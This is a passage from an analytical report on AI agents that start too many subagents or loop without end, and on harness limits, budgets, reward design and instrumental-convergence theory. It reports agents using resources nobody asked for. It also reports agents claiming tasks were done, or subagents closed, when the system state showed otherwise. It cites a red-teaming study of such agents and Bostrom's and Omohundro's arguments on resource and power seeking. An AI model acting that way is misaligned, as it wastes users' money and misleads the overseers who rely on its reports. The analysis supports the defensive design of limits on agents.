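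OpenAI's Codex started from a stricter default. Claude Fast lists a maximum depth of one and six concurrent agents, and users can raise both.

### Loops that depth limits do not catch

A single agent can also use many tokens if it gets stuck. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, siritch_369 describes subagents in the code editor Cursor that kept summarising their own history and made no progress. Cursor's staff suggested that the main agent had a context window of a million tokens, while the subagents ran on Grok 4.5, which has a smaller window. Cursor summarises the history once it fills a certain percentage of the window, but it can't shorten some parts of the context, such as the project's standing instructions.

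Let W be the size of the window, θ the share at which the harness summarises, F the part it can't shorten, and S the length of the summary. After each summary, the agent has room for

θW − F − S

new tokens. Suppose θ is 80%, F and S together take 150,000 tokens, and each turn adds 2,000. A window of a million tokens leaves room for 325 turns between summaries, and a window of 200,000 leaves room for five. If F and S grow by another 8,000 tokens, the smaller window leaves room for only one turn, and the agent spends about as many calls on summarising as on working. Each summary also requires the model to read most of the window again.

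This was a guess, which the staff suggested testing by running the subagents on the main agent's model. The thread doesn't include the result, and some of the user's details fit the explanation badly. The main agents also got stuck, despite having the large window, and the repository contained only three or four rules, each under 100 lines. Something else may have been filling the context.

A second user in the same thread reported a much larger run, in which an agent entered an "endless exploration/search loop" and used over 100 million tokens before the user stopped it by hand. Cursor's support refused a credit because charges beyond the subscription are non-refundable. The staff's diagnosis was a reply to the first user, and nobody in the thread diagnosed this run.

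The post doesn't mention how many agents were involved, but one would have been enough. With a 10,000-token starting prompt and 2,000 tokens added per turn, a single agent reads 100 million tokens in about 312 turns. Its history would then be about 630,000 tokens long, which still fits in a million-token window. Neither a depth cap nor a limit on the number of agents would have affected such a run. The user asked whether the agent would have continued until the whole budget was gone. Without a limit on turns or money, there is no obvious reason it would have stopped.

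*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a red-teaming study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for failures in agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, file systems, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers worked under both benign and adversarial conditions. The eleven case studies include "uncontrolled resource consumption" and denial-of-service conditions, in which a system becomes too busy to respond. The study's summary does not separate what the testers provoked from what the agents did in ordinary use, so it is evidence that agents with such broad access can consume resources without control, but not that they tend to do so unprompted.

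### What agents did when they reached a limit

In *Antigravity sub agents*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes trying the team feature of Google's coding tool Antigravity. The main agent started ten others. After a minute or two, it reported that all ten had timed out and exceeded their execution limits, and that it would redo their work itself, one part at a time. The user estimated that the failed attempt cost a few hundred credits.

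The limits stopped ten agents that weren't going to finish, but the user then had to pay for the same work again. The main agent planned to start over, so it had apparently received nothing usable from the ten. The user gives no logs and doesn't say whether the second attempt succeeded. The agents may not have wasted much compute, since an agent can run out of time while waiting for an overloaded server, and another user in the thread complained of "server is busy" errors.

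In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that Codex's limit on subagents blocked new ones too early. One user, whose limit was normally six subagents, got the error "agent thread limit reached" after starting two. The session was unusually long, with 1,400 turns in about 30 hours. Another user's Codex hit the limit on its fourth worker. It said it would clear out the completed older workers and then start the next one "as requested".

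Finished subagents were still occupying slots, although Codex had earlier reported closing them. One participant in the Codex thread thought an update had fixed the fault soon afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar mismatch, in which several agents reported completing tasks but the state of the system contradicted their reports. A harness should therefore count running agents from its own records, not from what the model reports.

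Codex didn't evade the limit of six when it cleared out old workers. The limit stayed in force, the old workers had finished, and the user had asked for another one. Other participants recommended the same cleanup.

When Claude Code reaches its concurrency limit, the next Agent call fails and returns an error message with an instruction not to retry. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) adds that Claude should finish the work directly or ask the user to raise the limit. Neither source reports how reliably Claude follows this intended behaviour.

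Doing the work directly can use more tokens than giving it to a subagent, because the agent re-reads its earlier history on every new turn. With the same prompt and turn sizes as before, an agent that works for 20 turns and then does another 20 turns of separate work reads a total of 1.96 million tokens. If a subagent does the second 20 turns, the two agents together read about 1.16 million tokens, though caching narrows the difference in price.

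### What each hard limit catches and misses

A limit on concurrent agents prevents a sudden burst but not a large total. If each subagent takes three minutes, 20 slots allow 400 subagents an hour, or 3,200 in an eight-hour night. Claude Code also never blocks a fork that the user starts, and it doesn't check the limit when a finished subagent resumes and takes up a slot.

When all slots are full, Claude Code returns an error instead of making the new subagent wait. In a nested system, waiting could freeze the whole run. If 20 subagents each kept a slot while waiting for a child that also needed one, none could finish.

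A depth limit stops agents from delegating to ever deeper levels of subagents, but it doesn't stop an orchestrator from starting hundreds of subagents on the first level, as a Claude Code workflow can.

Limiting the total number of subagents would catch both. Anthropic introduced its limit of 200 per session "to stop runaway delegation loops" but removed it after three weeks. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) explains that the limit was removed so that long sessions would no longer refuse new subagents. A session can last for days and cover many requests, so 200 subagents may come from fifty sensible jobs. A limit per request would better separate runaway delegation from normal use, though a large, legitimate request could still reach it.

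Turn limits suit a single agent that keeps repeating itself. Claude Code users can set a maximum for each type of subagent they define. A subagent that reaches its limit returns its output marked as partial, so the orchestrator can still use it. But the orchestrator can also resume the subagent, and might do so repeatedly if it misjudges the subagent's progress. Turn limits also don't restrict the number of agents. If each agent has a 20-turn limit, a fan-out of five and a depth of three would produce 156 agents, which could together read about 90 million tokens without any of them exceeding its limit.

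On 17 July, Anthropic also introduced a default limit of 200 web searches per session to stop "runaway search loops". This would stop an agent that keeps searching the web for a nonexistent source, but not one that keeps searching the same files.

Time limits catch agents that hang. Claude Code's check for stalled responses waits five minutes by default but doesn't catch a loop that keeps producing output. A limit on total running time would stop such a loop, but running time is a poor measure of compute. Twenty agents can use twenty times as many tokens per minute as one, while an agent on an overloaded server may use hardly any.

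A spending limit restricts cost, which is what most users complain about, but it works only if the harness counts what every agent in the tree spends. Claude Code has an option that sets a maximum budget in dollars, but according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, it had not been stopping background subagents. Anthropic had made background running the default on 1 July and fixed the fault on 21 July, so the option may have failed to stop most subagents for about three weeks. Claude Code now starts no new subagents once the budget is spent and stops those still running in the background.

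A spending limit also depends on an accurate price estimate. Until 21 August, Claude Code's estimates left out a 10% surcharge that some customers pay to have their data processed only in the United States. A $100 limit therefore let them spend $110.

A subscription's usage limit is weaker than a spending limit because Claude Code now continues by default once the usage limit resets, so a runaway run may only pause overnight.

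Changing the default behaviour can make a limit less necessary. In one mode of Claude Code's /loop command, Claude repeats a task and schedules the next round itself. Previously, if Claude finished a turn without scheduling another round, the harness scheduled one anyway. Since 6 November, the loop ends at that point unless the user restores the old behaviour. In BabyAGI, the model could not end a run this way.

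### Dividing a budget among nested agents

Even with a spending limit for the whole tree, one stuck subagent can use up the entire budget, and when the money runs out, the harness may halt the orchestrator before it has written its answer. Dividing the budget in advance addresses both problems.

Each agent gets an allowance. Before a parent starts a child, the harness reserves part of the parent's remaining allowance for that child, and the parent can no longer use it. The child can use its allowance or reserve parts of it for its own children. When a child finishes, any unused allowance goes back to its parent.

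Suppose an orchestrator has a million tokens. It keeps 200,000 for its own work and final report and starts four subagents with 200,000 each. One of these keeps 80,000 and starts two children with 60,000 each. The first child finishes after 25,000 tokens and returns 35,000. The second gets stuck in a loop, and the harness stops it at 60,000. Their parent can now use up to 115,000 tokens to finish the job. If it uses them all, its branch of the tree has used

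115,000 + 25,000 + 60,000 = 200,000 tokens,

which is exactly its allowance. The loop has cost 6% of the total budget, and the orchestrator's 200,000 tokens are untouched.

The same reasoning holds for a tree of any depth and fan-out. An agent without children can't exceed its allowance, because the harness stops it. A parent's own use and its children's allowances together can't exceed the parent's allowance. Each agent and its descendants therefore stay within that agent's allowance, from the lowest level up to the orchestrator, so the whole tree can't use more than a million tokens. The budget also limits the total number of agents to 100 if each one must read a starting prompt of at least 10,000 tokens.

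This guarantee holds only if the harness checks, before every model call, that the prompt and the longest permitted output fit within the agent's remaining allowance. If it checks only afterwards, each agent can exceed its allowance by one call. The guarantee also depends on reservations. Without them, four agents sharing a pot with 100,000 tokens left could all check the balance at the same moment, each start a call that uses 80,000, and together use 320,000.

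Anthropic's pooled budgets for organisations, introduced on 31 October, apply to people. A group of developers shares one monthly budget, and each member also has an individual limit. This limit keeps one developer from using up the pool, but it doesn't reserve a share for anyone.

If the parent reserves tokens for each subagent, it must divide the budget before it is clear which parts of the task are hard, so one subagent may run out just short of an answer while another has 150,000 tokens left over. Running subagents one at a time lets the parent pass unused tokens on to the next one, but it takes longer. The harness should also hold back enough of each allowance for a short report, so that an agent it stops can still pass on what it found.

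A fixed budget doesn't prevent overspawning either. The orchestrator could divide its 800,000 tokens among 50 subagents instead of four. Each would get 16,000, enough to read a 10,000-token starting prompt once but not to take a second turn.

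## What the cases have in common: effort, reward and missing prices

A budget limits how much a run can cost, but it doesn't explain why an orchestrator would start fifty subagents. The reported cases suggest six possible causes. The model may misjudge how hard the task is, its instructions may be vague, or the run may have no stopping condition. A mode or prompt may ask for thoroughness, or the harness may have a fault. The developer may also have trained the model with a reward for success but no penalty for using tokens.

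### Causes, case by case

| Case | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT and BabyAGI loops | No stop condition, and a poor record of earlier steps | Strong for BabyAGI, whose code has no exit; moderate for AutoGPT |
| Fifty subagents for a simple query in Anthropic's Research system | Misjudged difficulty, perhaps made worse by the early prompts | Moderate: the developers watched the runs but published no logs |
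| Three overlapping searches on semiconductors | Vague delegation message | Fairly strong: Anthropic published the message and what each subagent did |
| Endless searches for nonexistent sources | No stop condition | Moderate: the developers' own account, without logs |
| Opus 4.6 subagents for plain text searches | A tendency of the model, perhaps from training | Moderate for the tendency, none for the training |
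| Seventy agents for a "deep search" | A mode and a request that asked for thoroughness | Moderate: second-hand report, but the mode works this way |
| 199 agents and no answer | A built-in script with three checkers per claim | Weak: the arithmetic fits, but nobody has confirmed it |
| 1.7 million tokens and no output | A stuck agent, then a failed recovery | Weak: one second-hand account |
| Summary loops in Cursor | Harness fault | Weak: a guess by Cursor's staff |
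| 100 million tokens in a Cursor search loop | No effective limit on turns or money | Weak: no log or diagnosis |
| CopilotKit's $22,000 day | A written instruction that the new model followed less literally | Weak to moderate: a named author, but a tentative diagnosis |
| Twenty-three subagents and $47,000 | Unknown | None: no invoice, log or named user |

The runaway runs mostly involve missing stop conditions or harness faults, whereas the runs with too many agents mostly involve misjudged effort, or a mode or script that called for a lot of work.

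A missing stop condition explains why nothing ended the run, but not why the agent kept going. AutoGPT had probably lost track of its earlier searches, and the Research subagents couldn't be sure that a source didn't exist. Better instructions can help with both problems. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every delegation message give the exact question, the permitted sources and the point at which the subagent should stop and report uncertainty.

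None of the cases provides good evidence about training, because users can see what a model did but not which behaviour its developer rewarded. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) provides better evidence because it ran several models in the same harness on the same tasks. Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 averaged between 2.3 and 3.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 averaged 0.4 or fewer. Since the harness was the same, these differences must come from the models, either because of how their developers trained them to delegate or because they interpret the same prompt differently.

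The models that delegated most did not benefit most from the harness. Fable 5's score fell by 0.8 percentage points and GLM-5.2's rose by 0.5. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of its runs, made a statistically reliable gain. *APEX-Accounting* therefore attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences. But these figures come from comparing two harnesses, so they don't show what Fable 5 would have scored in the same harness with fewer subagents.

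### A reward without a price

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If S(k) is the probability of success with k agents, the average score is also S(k). One more agent changes it by

S(k + 1) − S(k).

If this difference is positive, however small, training favours the extra agent. Now suppose the developer subtracts a price c for every agent, so the average score is

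S(k) − ck.

An extra agent is now worth starting only if it raises the probability of success by more than c. If each agent adds less than the one before, the best k is where the marginal gain falls to c.

As a numerical example, suppose the agents are independent, like the searches considered earlier, each succeeds with probability q, and the orchestrator always recognises a correct answer. Then S(k) = 1 − (1 − q)^k, and the kth agent adds q(1 − q)^(k − 1). Let c be 0.01, so the developer would give up one percentage point of success to save one agent. The harness allows at most fifty agents.

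| Task | Chance per agent | Best number at c = 0.01 | Success at that number | Success with 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2 | 99.0% | Almost 100% |
| Medium | 30% | 10 | 97.2% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | 5% | 32 | 80.6% | 92.3% |

Without a price, fifty agents is the best number for all three tasks. With the price, the best number depends on the task's difficulty, and fifty is too many even for the hard task, because the last 18 agents cost 0.18 and add less than 0.12 to the probability of success. A price can also be too high. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of success, even the first would add less than it cost, and the trained model would learn to launch no agents.

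In practice, training on success alone gives a model very little incentive to use fifty agents on easy tasks. A third agent raises success on the easy task from 99% to 99.9%, and a developer would need more than 500 runs with each number of agents to detect the difference reliably. Further agents add almost nothing to the reward, but they don't reduce it either. A model that has learned to start many agents on hard tasks, and that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, may therefore start many on easy tasks too. This is the most plausible version of the training hypothesis. It requires hard training tasks, no penalty for extra agents and a model that judges difficulty poorly, so it is compatible with misjudged effort as an explanation. Developers also have good reason to train on hard tasks, such as the BrowseComp questions, on which Anthropic found that success rose with token use.

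*APEX-Accounting* measured a similar decline in marginal gains as dollar budgets increased. Raising Fable 5's budget from $1 to $5 added 30.4 percentage points to its score. Going from $5 to $10 added another 6.3, and going from $10 to $50 another 6.7. If the model uses its whole budget, each additional point costs about 13 cents in the first range, 79 cents in the second and $6 in the third. Of these four budgets, someone who values a point at $1 should choose $10, but a model that has learned only to maximise its score would use the full $50.

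### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator to delegate

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes in unusual detail how the company trained an orchestrator to start subagents. Moonshot calls the system Agent Swarm and claims in its launch announcement that the system can direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 coordinated steps.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot did not treat their work as behaviour to adjust. It did this to avoid having to work out which subagents deserved credit, since the final answer alone doesn't show which ones did well or badly.

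The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the result of the task. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for starting subagents, to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. This can happen even when delegation would eventually work better, because an orchestrator that has not yet learned to split tasks well will probably score worse when it delegates. Training then steers it away from delegation before it has had enough practice.

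In the price model, a reward for starting subagents is a negative price. If the reward is b per agent, the average score is S(k) + bk, which keeps rising even after S(k) has levelled off. Moonshot calls this failure spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot therefore added r_finish, which rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. This discourages hopeless subtasks but would not obviously discourage trivial ones, because a subagent with a single fact to look up will nearly always finish.

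Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result. This removed the bonus for starting subagents but didn't add a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the exact schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training ran without the bonus. If the orchestrator was still starting unnecessary subagents when the bonus ended, the remaining reward would have done little to discourage this on tasks where the extra agents didn't harm the result.

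### A price on time

Moonshot did limit one resource. It constrained training by critical steps, which measure the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. In each stage of a run, the orchestrator takes some steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents in parallel. The stage counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, and the total is

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

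Suppose a job needs 40 steps of research and one step to write the answer. A single agent takes 41 steps. An orchestrator could instead spend one step starting four subagents, which each do ten research steps in parallel, and one step writing the answer. That takes 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If the orchestrator also starts 46 more subagents that each repeat ten of the same research steps, the total work rises from 42 steps to 502, but the critical steps stay at 12.

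Moonshot correctly argues that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. But the measure doesn't penalize them either, because it counts time and ignores the amount of parallel work. This may be a reasonable choice for a company that wants fast answers, but it creates an incentive that should worry a user who pays by the token.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) separates the two quantities. It defines the "sequential-equivalent cost" as the number of steps the whole group would take if it ran them one after another, and divides this by the critical path to get the speedup. In the example, the four subagents give a speedup of 3.5. The 46 useless ones raise it to almost 42, because they add steps without making the answer arrive any sooner. A high speedup therefore can't show whether work was wasted unless the total work is also known.

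Moonshot has also trained models to use fewer tokens. Its method, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one phase, a correct answer to a problem the model usually solves is rewarded only if it stays within a token budget. Moonshot sets this budget from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. In the other phase, the model can use tokens up to the general limit. Moonshot alternates because models trained under a strict budget tended not to make good use of extra tokens on hard problems. In tests on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with hardly any loss of performance.

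So a developer can penalize token use without making the model much worse. Moonshot doesn't explain whether Toggle's budget applied to Agent Swarm or included the subagents' tokens. If the budget counted only the orchestrator's output, the orchestrator could easily have stayed within it by delegating.

### What the swarm gained

Agent Swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. But the single agent reached 74.9% when the harness discarded its history each time the context grew too long, so most of the 17.8-point gain may come from having more room for context, which doesn't necessarily require a swarm. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts at once, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. On Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks the company designed to reward parallel work, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

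The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, but it could still have used more tokens. If an average of ten agents were running and each worked as fast as the single agent, a run that finished 4.5 times faster would involve about 2.2 times as much work. Moonshot reports the swarm's scores, running times and critical steps, but not its total token use.

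*SwarmBench* (2026), an independent test of orchestrators, found that K2.5 ran the most subagents at once. Its time saving was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash achieved the largest saving with a moderate number. K2.5 may have started some unnecessary subagents, or it may have divided the work unevenly, so that most subagents finished early and the run had to wait for the slowest.

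*Kimi K2.5* therefore supports part of the training hypothesis. Moonshot rewarded an orchestrator for starting subagents, knew the orchestrator might start useless ones to collect the reward, and limited time rather than total work. The report doesn't show how often the finished model overspawns, and it provides no evidence about how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the models in the reported cases.

### What extra agents do to the result

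If extra agents make the result worse, success-only training should discourage them even if it doesn't penalise their use. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra agents make results worse. They compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents in 260 configurations, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. The agents had the same tools and prompts in each arrangement.

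The average change from using several agents was −0.3%, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, the same arrangement lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%.

One PlanCraft task was to make a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. The orchestrated system used one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall. Kim and colleagues call the first two agents' work redundant. The delegation was clearly unnecessary, but the experimenters had fixed the number of agents in advance, so the study measures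 the harm and overhead of extra agents, not how readily a model starts them when it has the choice.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents between one and nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with more. An orchestrated system using Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five. S(k) can therefore rise, level off and fall. A model trained only on success would have some reason to stop adding agents near the peak, but no reason to limit the compute used to reach it.

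Averaged over the benchmarks, an orchestrated system took almost four times as many turns as a single agent (27.7 versus 7.2) and succeeded about as often (46.3% versus 46.6% of the time). The single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This ratio is puzzling because Kim and colleagues report giving all systems the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per run on average, and systems with equal success rates and equal token use would also have equal success per token. The matched budget must therefore have left out some of the tokens that the efficiency figure includes.

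*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, a follow-up, criticises the same part of the design, noting that Kim and colleagues matched an average and described no ceiling that the harness enforced during each run. The follow-up gives every system a hard ceiling, charges messages between agents to the same budget, and counts running out of tokens as a valid end to a run.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a type of task. This fits the price model, since a high S(1) leaves little to gain. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work. The 45% figure is less certain because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

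*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* tested five multi-agent designs with models from three families on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. With equal thinking budgets, a single agent did as well as the multi-agent designs or better, except when the experimenters degraded its ability to use its context.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation between tasks to how their steps depend on each other. It represents a run as a network of steps and looks for single links whose removal would split the network into independent parts. Subagents tended to help when few links connected the parts, while one agent often did better on tightly linked work. A larger pool of agents or deeper nesting did not reliably help.

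### Repeated steps and missed endings

The best-known study of how these systems fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. They annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because some come from how developers organise the agents.

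Two of the types closely match what happens in runaway runs. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines "step repetition" as needlessly redoing completed steps without new context, and "unaware of termination" as failing to recognise that the stopping conditions have been met.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same types to its own investigation agents and found rates of 15.7% for step repetition, 12.4% for missed termination and 6.2% for stopping too early. These rates describe one kind of agent and may not apply to others. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, repetition was more common in successful runs (71%) than in failed ones (59%). An agent may have good reason to repeat a step, for example to check a result after changing something else. A harness that stopped every agent at its first repetition would therefore end many runs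 that were going to succeed.

### A direct measure of overspawning

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, come closest to measuring overspawning directly. They took 166 office-type tasks, such as preparing a presentation from research papers, and judged that 89 called for subagents and that a single agent could do the other 77 efficiently enough. They then let eight models decide whether to delegate, and ran the same models as single agents for comparison.

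The table shows how often each model used at least one subagent, not counting subagents that only planned.

| Model | Tasks labelled as needing subagents | Tasks labelled as not needing them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% | 26.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 84.3% | 59.7% | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.2% | 57.1% | 26.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.1% | 50.6% | 22.5 |
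| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% | 30.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% | 32.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% | 11.3 |

The middle column is the rate of unnecessary delegation, but the difference is a better measure of judgement. A model could get a low rate by hardly ever delegating, as MiniMax M3 did. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost every time, whether or not the label indicated it was needed. The other models distinguished between the two groups somewhat, but none did so very well.

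On tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol delegated and succeeded, it also cost about 2.6 times as much as the single agent. Its success rate on the tasks it delegated was about a quarter lower than when it worked alone. Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues found 124 cases in which unnecessary delegation raised the cost of a task the model still solved. These cases fit the definition of overspawning almost exactly, because the single agent had reached the same result for less.

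The prompt also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash delegated on 9.0% of the tasks that didn't need it when it could choose among general-purpose subagents. The rate rose to 57.1% when the harness instead offered specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder. The model and tasks were the same, so a longer list of attractive options was apparently enough to produce many more unnecessary subagents. All the figures in the table come from the version with specialists, and the instructions also included examples of delegation. GPT-5.6 Sol might well delegate less under a plainer prompt.

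The labels also have a weakness, because Ding and colleagues wrote them to maximise parallel work and keep the orchestrator's context short, without testing whether subagents improved the result of each task. When they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal delegation plan for each task, its success rate was practically the same as a single agent's. With the plan, it needed about 13% fewer critical steps but cost roughly three times as much. For a user who cares more about money than time, many of the subagents labelled "needed" were therefore unnecessary too, and the middle column understates the problem.

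*MS-Eval*'s rate records whether a model delegated, so one unnecessary subagent counts the same as fifty. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) offers some evidence on the number of subagents, from 354 runs of each of several coding agents. The agents generally started more subagents on harder tasks, which suggests that they adjust their effort to difficulty. OpenAI's Codex ran few subagents at once, with average peaks between 1.2 and 3. The study doesn't establish how many of these subagents the tasks needed.

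Kimi K3 makes it harder to argue that rewarding delegation at one stage inevitably leads to models that delegate too much. Moonshot had rewarded its earlier model, K2.5, for starting subagents, yet K3 delegated unnecessarily less often than six of the other seven models. It was also the only model for which delegation improved success, speed and cost together. However, the test harness was a modified version of Moonshot's own coding tool, which may have favoured K3, and *MS-Eval* doesn't describe how Moonshot trained it.

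## Do these cases show agents seeking resources?

An orchestrator that starts fifty subagents for a simple question uses far more computing power than anyone asked for. Writers on AI risk have argued since 2007 that capable AI systems would tend to gather resources whatever their goals. Overspawning could be an early example, but that depends on why the agent started so many subagents, and most reports describe only how much computing power it used.

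### The thesis and its conditions

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to pursue both. He adds that such a system might copy itself or create "proxy agents" that work for the same goal, partly to guard against the loss of any one copy.

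In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent may pursue any of these without valuing it for its own sake.

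Bostrom is mainly writing about a hypothetical superintelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. He also accepts that an agent with no easy way to get resources may often find them not worth pursuing.

Overspawning seems to fit the thesis poorly, given Omohundro's efficiency drive. He argues that a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would be equally useful for any of its purposes. Suppose an orchestrator has 50 subagents for two equally important questions. Each subagent has a 90% chance of answering the easy question and a 5% chance of answering the hard one, independently of the others. The best division is three subagents on the easy question and 47 on the hard one. A fourth subagent on the easy question would add only 0.09 percentage points to the chance of answering it, while the 47th on the hard question adds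 0.47. Putting all 50 on the easy question would therefore be a mistake by the standard of rationality that the thesis assumes.

Spawning extra subagents would be less of a mistake if the orchestrator had no other use for them and using them had no downside. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as this has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. Training that rewards success without penalizing token use creates roughly these conditions. A model trained this way might spawn a third and a fourth verifier for every claim, even though its task is modest and has a clear end.

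### Having resources and pursuing them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that resources would be useful to an agent and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The second does not follow from the first, because pursuing something takes time and effort and may fail. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would only delay the delivery.

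To find out whether rationality favours resources in general, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires we know nothing about. Let W stand for a way the world might turn out, D(W) for how strongly the agent desires it, and P_A(W) for how likely the agent thinks W is if it performs act A. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

Σ D(W) · P_A(W).

Gallow then draws the desires at random, without favouring any outcome over another. In a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, even if A would bring it more resources. With n options, the agent has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing each one, which is 25% when there are three.

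He finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, acts that preserve its desires and acts that give it more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The bias towards having more choices later comes closest, but it would discourage overspawning whenever the budget is limited, because an orchestrator that uses its budget on unnecessary subagents has fewer options afterwards.

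The result for single decisions is weak evidence about resources, because resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later. It is also strange to model Claude Code as having random desires, since it gets its task from a user and its dispositions from training. But Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing doesn't depend on random desires, and it matters for overspawning because showing that extra subagents could help with almost any task does not show that a model starts them for that reason.

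It also isn't clear how much an action must help a goal to count as promoting it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If it just means making success more likely, an eleventh search for an easy fact counts, even though the first ten have almost certainly found the answer. On that account, nearly any extra agent is useful for nearly any goal, so its usefulness is poor evidence of anything.

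### Language agents and surplus keys

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built around language models are easier to keep to their intended goals than earlier AI systems. Their examples include AutoGPT and BabyAGI. A user gives a language agent its goal in ordinary words, and the agent stores its goals and plans as text that people can read.

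Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument on experiments with agents that had no language model and learned from rewards alone. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to an environment with few chests and many keys, it collected keys as well as opening chests. Another agent learned to pick up shields for protection from monsters and kept picking them up after the monsters were gone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that rewarding an agent for reaching a goal also rewards any reliable means to it, so training can lead the agent to value the means for its own sake. They expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs, because a language model can understand that extra keys won't open any more chests.

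They illustrate the effect on risk with an estimate by Carlsmith, who put the chance that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence, with catastrophic results, at about 10%. This is the product of four probabilities:

- 0.4 that systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than similar systems without that safeguard
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that cause them to seek power
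- 0.4 that this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered
- 0.95 that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which brings the total to about 0.05%. Milder reductions bring it to 1.9%. They offer these figures as illustrations rather than measurements.

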